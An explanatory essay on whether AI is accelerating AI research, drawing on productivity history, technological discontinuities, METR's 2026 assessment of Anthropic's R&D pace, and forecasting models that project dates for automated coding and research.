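In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then returned to about 3% a year, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, and stayed there for roughly a decade before slowing again.

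Statisticians may have missed some earlier gains, especially in services, where output is hard to measure. But the growth of such industries explains only about 12% of the slowdown. Missed gains would also look like a slowdown only if they grew over time, since a constant error would lower measured growth equally in every period.

Evidence from individual companies supports David's explanation better. Companies that invested heavily in computers seemed to earn surprisingly high returns, but much of the surplus disappeared once researchers allowed for what these companies had also spent on training, skilled workers and reorganisation. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that such spending can make a new technology look harmful at first, because companies pay for the changes before output rises.

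### The case for a long lag

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The two economists accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but argue that it will affect output with "long and variable lags", so annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, although they do not call it a forecast.

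That baseline would already be a large change. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% for the next ten to double income within the same 15 years.

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits an explosion. They argue that it would require all of the following:

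- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- Spending remains high on the things that machines make, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce physical inputs and other goods that still need people.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

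Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could satisfy the last condition but would not guarantee the others. A hospital or building firm might still take years to change how it works. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry overlook this because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

Moll has also made a public bet, whose terms appear in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Such a rise would equal about seven years of normal growth, and measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. At these stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the probability of such a rise is 20%.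 They might want a higher probability in practice, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have just become much richer.

The long-run record favours Moll. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's essay on AI, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. Neither electric light nor later inventions moved income far from that path for long. But the steady average doesn't show that these technologies had no effect on growth. If ideas were getting harder to find throughout this period, the technologies may have prevented a slowdown.

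In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, the economist Tamay Besiroglu notes that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Whole economies can therefore sometimes reorganise quickly. But these countries could adopt methods that already worked elsewhere, while the first users of AI have to discover how to organise work around it. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including that earlier technological revolutions had not produced it. They concluded that none decisively ruled it out, since AI might substitute for human labour far more broadly than earlier technologies did.

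### AI companies as their own first users

The history of adoption is less relevant to AI research than to the wider economy, because an AI company can use a new system before anyone else can buy it. The company doesn't have to market the system to itself or build a new factory, and it can run the new system in the same data centre as the old one. Chan and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI automates. The research is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have both expert knowledge of their own work and unmatched data about it. Automating it would also give them an advantage over competitors.

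AI adoption has been fast. AI went from writing a small part of Anthropic's approved code to writing most of it in 16 months, whereas electric motors took about 30 years to make a similar gain in their share of factory power.

But a technology can be widely adopted before it produces most of its gains. Electric motors supplied half of factory power by 1919, yet the productivity surge had barely begun. An AI company might likewise add AI to a process designed for people, in which meetings, code reviews and queues for experiments limit the overall speed. It might then have to redesign the process to get most of the benefit. It could do this much faster than an industrialist could replace a factory, but redesigning it would not remove a shortage of compute for experiments.

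Slow adoption in the rest of the economy could also slow AI research indirectly. AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors. If customers take a decade to find profitable uses for AI, these companies may be able to afford less compute for research than they could if adoption were faster. If better software accelerates research on existing chips, it avoids this problem, at least at first.

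Given these distinctions, Moll and Imas disagree less than they appear to with forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion. AI research could speed up dramatically while national output grew by 4% or 5% a year. Using the electrification lag to date the full automation of AI research would mean applying it to the wrong event.

### How often technology jumps

Besides accelerating, a technology can depart from its past trend by making a sudden jump, after which progress may return to its old speed. AI Impacts (2015), a research group, surveyed such jumps and updated the project until 2021. The researchers collected 38 measures of technological progress and extrapolated each one from earlier data, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve. They calculated how many years of progress at the past rate each new record represented. They counted a record as a discontinuity if it was more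 than ten years ahead of the trend, and as a large one if it was more than a hundred years ahead.

| Measure | Event | Size of the jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of military transport across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
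| Warmest superconductor | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 140 |
| Errors in image recognition | The neural network AlexNet, 2012 | Less than 10 |
| Rating of the best chess program | All progress from 1984 to 2018 | No jump of more than 10 |
| Syphilis deaths in the United States | Introduction of penicillin | No jump of more than 10 |

Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one discontinuity. Twelve, or 32%, had a large one that still appeared under reasonable changes in how the researchers extrapolated the trend. The average chance of such a large, clear jump in a given measure was about 0.1% per year, or roughly 1% per decade.

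That figure is a poor base rate for AI. AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency as only a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The average also combines old periods with recent ones, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the expected trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for this. Similarly, a forecaster who already expects AI progress to accelerate would find a given advance less surprising.

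Discontinuities were also more common in measures of single features than in measures of overall performance. The sixteen measures of single features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six measures that were closer to a product's overall performance averaged 0.3, and none had a large jump. Engineers can often improve one feature dramatically by sacrificing others, so a test score may jump without a comparable jump in AI's overall ability to do research.

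Some jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily for years before 1919, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough. When they could, several years of progress in speed showed up in the record at once. Full automation of AI research might happen the same way if AI systems improved steadily at most tasks but depended on people for a few. Someone who tracked the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. The equivalent for AI research would be tracking the tasks that still need people.

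A jump is different from self-sustaining acceleration, but sharp changes in the rate of progress were also common in the survey. They occurred in 15 measures, and in 14 of these at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. New materials and physical principles can therefore speed up progress in a field without a feedback loop.

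Before AI Impacts expanded the survey, it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group judged a large jump in progress towards advanced AI unlikely by default and found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. The later count of 88 discontinuities is a reason to raise that default probability somewhat. It is weak evidence about AI research in particular, where progress on the two measures the group examined, in chess and image recognition, was fairly smooth.

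### The closest precedent

Chip design most resembles automated AI research, because computers do a growing share of the skilled, intellectual work on their successors. This precedent supports the prediction that partial automation will help maintain rapid progress without accelerating it. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly argues that AI's feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the shortfall is less than a factor of two, though their calculation is rough and probably generous.

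The comparison with chips fails at full automation, because progress in chips has always depended on human designers, and full automation would remove them. Better software can also be used without being manufactured first. This is true of compilers too, but people have always chosen how to improve them. Machine tools had to be physically built before they could help make better ones, and they relied on people to correct their errors.

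Steam and electricity are better guides to what happens outside AI companies, because they show that an economy can take decades to reorganise around a technology that already works. But their users had to replace buildings and machinery, while many AI users can start with the computers they already own.

| Technology | Did it help to make its successor? | How much of that work did it take over? | Did progress speed up? | How long did the gains take? |
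|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Yes, by cutting parts for new machine tools | Much of the cutting, little of the design | Unclear, as no single measure captures it | Many decades |
| Compilers | Yes, by translating their own code | Nearly all the translation, almost none of the design | No, program speed doubled about every 18 years | Minutes to use a new version, years to find improvements |
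| Computer chips | Yes, by running design software | Most of the detailed layout, but not all design or manufacturing | No, transistor counts doubled about every two years | Roughly two years per generation |
| Steam power | Partly, by driving machine tools | Little of the design | Productivity gains increased after 1830 | More than 50 years from Watt's first engines |
| Electric power | Partly, by driving factory machinery | Little of the design | Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s | About 40 years from the first power stations |
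| Computers in offices | Mainly through the chip loop | Not a separate research loop | Productivity growth rose for about a decade from 1995 | About 25 years from the first microprocessor |

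## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The 17-month example starts with software that doubles every 4.5 months. If AI has already made software improve twice as fast, and that pace holds until full automation, the same nine doublings take about eight and a half months. Forecasters therefore need a recent estimate of how much AI has sped up software progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

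The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is described in a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

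The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track years of progress, because early models fail every question on a hard test and later models answer every question on an easy one. The index therefore scores each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the gap between the two scores determines the model's chance of success. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link it to the public index, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

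To detect an acceleration, analysts fit one line to scores before a certain date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. The table gives METR's estimates, as reported by Bot Mutiny.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
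| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team shared it.

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't show whether the pace of progress has barely increased or nearly tripled.

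METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so even an ordinary pace afterward would look like an acceleration.

A third complication is that Mythos, a family of Anthropic models introduced in 2026, scored well above the earlier ones. A one-time jump would raise the average pace without changing the pace afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a one-time jump, but argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule it out. There may have been both a jump and a faster pace after it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter finds that a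 jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the chart well. A forecaster who accepts that explanation would start from 1.63 instead of 1.9.

METR also used evidence beyond the index, but readers cannot examine most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which is the growth rate of A needed for the idea production function. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the analysis behind this finding.

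Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. In April 2026 it said AI's effect fell well short of doubling its overall pace. In August its public report put the effect below a factor of two, while a private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

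### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The AI-driven speed-up is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1 for the lower and higher figures of 1.3 and 3.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

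Training compute is not the only compute that matters, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

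If AI doubles the work researchers get done, and the company also doubles its experimental compute relative to the earlier trend, software progress doubles, with compute accounting for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for this kind of growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If the share were exactly half, AI would speed up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3.

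Whether to count the extra chips as an effect of AI depends on the purpose. Anthropic may have bought them because AI made its researchers more productive. But a model of acceleration with compute held fixed has to exclude the chips' contribution.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of counting AI's help twice. Many models multiply a baseline pace by the speedup from AI. That baseline should be the pace without AI, which is about 1.2 times the old pace on METR's central figures. Starting from the doubled pace would inflate the forecast, because that pace already includes AI's help.

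### Anthropic's figures on automation and code

Anthropic also reports the share of its research that AI does, which is different from how much AI speeds the research up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

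If the AI-led 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be smaller, because AI-led work still takes time and supervision, or larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. The share is therefore better suited to tracking automation than to setting a forecast's starting speed. According to METR's interviews, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might come soon.

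The amount of code that researchers produce allows a rougher estimate of the labour uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, the uplift is:

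8^0.5 = about 2.8

The estimated uplift barely depends on how easily code replaces other research work. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, replacement is hard and researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. At an elasticity of 3, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and an hourly gain of about fourfold is enough to produce the same amount. The uplifts in the two cases are 2.75 and 3.07.

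The quality of the code matters more. Early evidence suggested that people using AI wrote nearly twice as many lines for the same kind of task. If Anthropic's code had grown longer by that much, Kwa's estimate of the uplift would fall to between 1.8 and 2.1, after allowing for AI helping less on important code. Researchers may also be using AI to write programs that contribute little and that they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

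With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes software research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Overall AI progress also depends on training compute, so it speeds up less. If software contributes half to two-thirds of overall progress, that progress becomes about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is lower than METR's central estimate, but it covers an earlier period and leaves out any help from AI with work other than coding.

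### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in the other direction, inferring the labour uplift from the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI's help with research directly speeds up only the software part of effective compute, so software progress has to more than double its rate to double the total growth rate. If software and training compute each contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from software, three times its old rate. If software starts at two units out of three, doubling the total to six requires five units from software, 2.5 times its old rate. Cotra therefore estimates that software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast,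 then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to software research. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that compute follows its earlier path. The speed of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold, the square of the speed-up. The table shows how much the required increase depends on the weight given to labour.

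| Weight of labour | Uplift needed for software to improve twice as fast | Uplift needed for software to improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 times | 27 times |

The uplift could be much smaller if experimental compute also grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles software progress, so a twofold uplift would then be enough.

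The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose that lambda and beta in the growth equation are both 1, that software efficiency would have tripled in a year without AI's help, and that AI doubles the pace for six months. Developers gain an extra half-year of progress, which leaves A about 1.73 times as high as it would have been. Further improvements are then 1.73 times as hard, so keeping the doubled pace takes 3.46 times the usual effort (2 × 1.73). With equal weights, that requires 12 times the labour (3.46 squared) instead of four times as much.

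Cotra estimates that the required uplift is perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. In the example, the required uplift would be 81-fold if software had improved three times as fast for the same six months. A tenfold uplift therefore fits best if the software speed-up was closer to twofold than threefold, if it began recently, or if ideas get harder to find more slowly than in the example.

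Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But the agreement adds little, because employees voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. In a METR experiment that Kwa recalls, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%, though those developers, unlike Anthropic's staff, had little experience with AI.

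Cotra's tenfold uplift is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and writing ten times as fast. This would get more done than a tenfold larger workforce, because ten people in a team have to coordinate and so get less than ten times as much done as one person.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A large uplift can still leave the feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration. What matters is how much extra research effort each improvement in AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three quantities:

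r × (elasticity of effort to capabilities) × (elasticity of capabilities to A) > 1

The first is the returns to research, which equals 1 on their assumptions, so doubling A has to at least double research effort. Their threshold of 15% a point implies that doubling A adds about five points to the index, because five successive 15% gains double the total (1.15^5 = 2.01).

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 points falls short of this:

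4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9% a point

Five points at 9% each raise effort by only 54%, so each doubling of A leads to much less than a doubling of effort. The threshold depends on r, however. At r = 1.39, the value in the 17-month example, it falls to about 11% per point, not far above the observed 9%. At r = 0.5, it rises to about 32%.

The newer figure of 12-fold probably doesn't change the conclusion. Over the same 16 points, it would come to about 17% a point, just above the 15% threshold. But it meets that threshold only if the models improved by about 17 points or fewer, and they had probably improved by more than that by October. Kwa dates the fourfold report to March 2026, seven months before the later polls. On METR's chart, Anthropic's models improve by about 29 points a year, as dprkay notes. At that rate they would have gained about 17 more points in those seven months, for a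 total of about 33. This total is rough because the 16 points come from Epoch AI's version of the index and the 29 from Anthropic's.

Even a correct labour uplift overstates the rise in total effort, which also includes experimental compute. The table shows both corrections.

| Labour uplift | Weight of labour | Rise in total effort | Gain per point over 16 points | Gain per point over 33 points |
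|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1 (compute ignored) | 12 times | 17% | 8% |
| 12 times | 0.55 | 3.9 times | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 7% | 4% |
| 12 times | One-third | 2.3 times | 5% | 3% |

Only the first row passes the 15% threshold, and only over the shorter distance. Cotra's own tenfold estimate and weight for labour give a result well below the threshold.

These corrections make Naam's sceptical estimate of September 2026 look less extreme. If its five- to tenfold shortfall refers to the same threshold, each point now raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. A fourfold uplift over 16 points, with a labour weight of one-third, gives about 3%. Naam could therefore differ from Cunningham and colleagues mainly on how much of the reported uplift reaches total effort. But if r is well above 1, or if staff reports leave out some of AI's contribution, even Naam's lower figures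 understate how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

### Why a doubled pace is not enough

METR compared two average speeds while Anthropic was also hiring people and adding compute. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising without growth in staff or compute. If AI doubled the pace once and its help then stopped growing, each doubling of A would take half as long as before, but later doublings would not get shorter. With ideas getting harder to find and no further growth in effort, they would get longer.

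The index has also accelerated before. Epoch AI found that its best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so a new method can raise the pace about as much as AI's help appears to have done since. In another analysis, Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, again apparently because of reasoning models. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of that earlier acceleration.

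Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates what the findings imply about the date of full automation from what they imply about the period afterwards. On the date, Davidson now expects full automation considerably sooner, since AI is both better at research and improving faster than expected. The case for an intelligence explosion has become only moderately stronger, because it depends on three links:

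- Better AI has to do more research work. The evidence for this link has strengthened the most, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour.
- More labour has to raise total research effort, even with fixed compute. Davidson sees only a little new support here.
- More effort has to produce better AI. If some of the recent progress came from new methods instead of extra effort, the returns to research may be higher than they seemed.

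Davidson argues that if labour drove the doubling, the strictest views about compute as a bottleneck must be wrong. For instance, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a compute weight of two-thirds, unlimited labour could raise effort by only half. But if Anthropic increased its experimental compute at the same time, the doubling could be consistent with even a strict bottleneck. Davidson also accepts that a compute shortage could start to limit progress later.

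If AI added little labour, something else must explain why progress sped up. One possibility is higher returns to ordinary research, which would also strengthen any future feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### Fast progress on tasks that are easy to check

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. AI developers can train models on such tasks more easily, so these may be improving faster than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps to improve AI software, while broad capability produces value in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into software research:

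A → narrow capability → faster improvement in A

Software could therefore accelerate by itself while broad capability did not. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises the speed of software progress by 1.2%. This is above the threshold of 1, so the growth rate of A rises by about 0.2%. If each 1% rise in A also makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further software gains, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%. This could happen if making models larger and more efficient were enough for them to surpass people at optimising software, while other work depended on scarce data.

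Checkable work includes much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, so speeding up only checkable work would still affect the rest of the economy, though unevenly. AI research also has parts that are hard to check. Even when an agent runs an experiment with a clear result, the researcher may still have to decide what to try next. If AI improves quickly at running experiments but slowly at choosing them, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could stall, and benchmark scores might not show it.

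Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, since developers cannot raise the count just by tuning a model for a test. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. But all three fields contain many results that are easy to check, so a higher rate could reflect narrow progress. A flat rate would not rule out faster AI research either, since companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

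## Forecast dates and how they were produced

To turn a measured pace of progress into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how far AI is from doing all the research. Published forecasts use different measures of that distance, such as computing power, the length of tasks AI can complete, or how much faster AI makes a programmer.

### Dates from computing power

One early method is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much it would take to train a system like one, and then find the year when developers could afford that much. According to AI Futures Project, Moravec used the brain's computing speed in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 version added forecasts of spending, chip prices and software efficiency, and gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

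Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added the feedback loop. Its main inputs are the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, and the gap between that level and the level at which AI can do 20% of tasks. The model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, then repeats four steps:

- Effective compute determines what share of the tasks AI can do.
- That share, together with the compute for experiments and for running AI, determines research effort.
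- An idea production function turns the effort into more efficient software.
- Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute.

With Davidson's parameter values, AI could do almost everything by 2040.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, but it covers the whole economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the last turns automation into output, part of which pays for more compute. The model calculates how much a planner who could foresee the results would spend on chips, research and everything else, rather than projecting investment from past trends. Real investors are less certain and don't capture all the benefits of research, so users can switch on options that make the planner more cautious or short-sighted. The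 model reaches general AI in 2034 with its median settings, according to AI Futures Project. It leaves out limits on data and assumes that the set of tasks never changes.

Dates from such models depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with what happened. Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected software efficiency to grow by 30% a year, and it grew by 200%. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input.

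The article estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. With 30% annual software growth, effective compute rises 4.7-fold a year and takes nine years to increase a millionfold. With 200% growth, it rises 10.8-fold a year and takes less than six. AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs match recent progress. The 2040 date therefore came mostly from the inputs, not from how the model treats feedback.

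### A simulation that starts at full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, covers only what happens after AI takes over the research. It defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that compute then stays fixed and that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

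Three parameters largely determine the result.

| Parameter | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | About 10 orders of magnitude |

The initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold and averaged about fivefold, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up combined to an average of 14-fold. The range for r is based on historical data, adjusted for fixed compute and for AI becoming more capable. The estimate of the room for improvement involves the most guesswork.

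The simulation then adds up doublings of software efficiency:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is lambda times the weight of labour in research. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

With the central values and p set at 0.3, the eightfold speed-up initially cuts software's doubling time from three months to 11 days. The doubling time shortens only slightly more, to about ten days, before r drops below 1 and it starts to lengthen. By the end of a year, software has doubled about 22 times, which would have taken five and a half years at the old pace. Since Forethought attributes half of past AI progress to software, that is a little under three years of overall progress. If the initial eightfold pace had continued, the total would have been four years. In this central case, most of the gain comes from the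 jump at full automation, and the slowdown from falling r outweighs the brief acceleration.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from the ranges.

| Overall AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The report warns against trusting the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

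Like the 17-month example, this simulation starts at full automation, so it gives no calendar date. The 60% probability is also conditional on full automation. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 should therefore give about an 18% chance (30% × 60%) of full automation by then followed by such a year.

### How the AI Futures Model gets from coding to research

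The AI Futures Model covers the lead-up to full automation and what follows. It divides research skill into coding and research taste, which here also includes learning from experiments. Better coding lets a company run more experiments, up to a limit set by its compute. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Together the two skills determine how fast software improves, and better software then raises both.

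The model's milestones are easy to confuse, because AI that can do all the coding may still choose experiments badly.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI has the research taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task |

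The original version projected the path to an automated coder by extending METR's time horizon to a task length the forecaster chose, adjusting for changes in compute and staff and for AI's own contribution.

The time from an automated coder to a superhuman researcher depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated and how fast it is improving. In an August 2026 version of the model, Lifland, one of its developers, assumed that a top researcher's experiments are worth about four times as much as a typical researcher's. AI with a top researcher's taste can therefore get more from the same chips. The later acceleration depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case published in December 2025, it did not. With compute and coding ability fixed, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the one before, though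 the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for its coding milestone. Lifland then moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for possible mistakes and data shortages. The adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of reaching it after 2085.

These dates were later than those of the group's previous model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a somewhat more demanding coding milestone, and the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to less help from AI before that milestone. In the old model, a permanent doubling of research speed from AI also permanently doubled software growth, which amounts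 to a beta of zero in the growth equation. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. New parameter values, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and the compute needed for experiments each added about a year.

### From task lengths to uplift

By August 2026, the group had found a better unit than task length. Nobody knows how long a task AI must complete before it can replace every programmer, but it is easier to say how much faster programming would then be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecast assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

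months left = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo, the group's founder, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
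| None | May 2028 |
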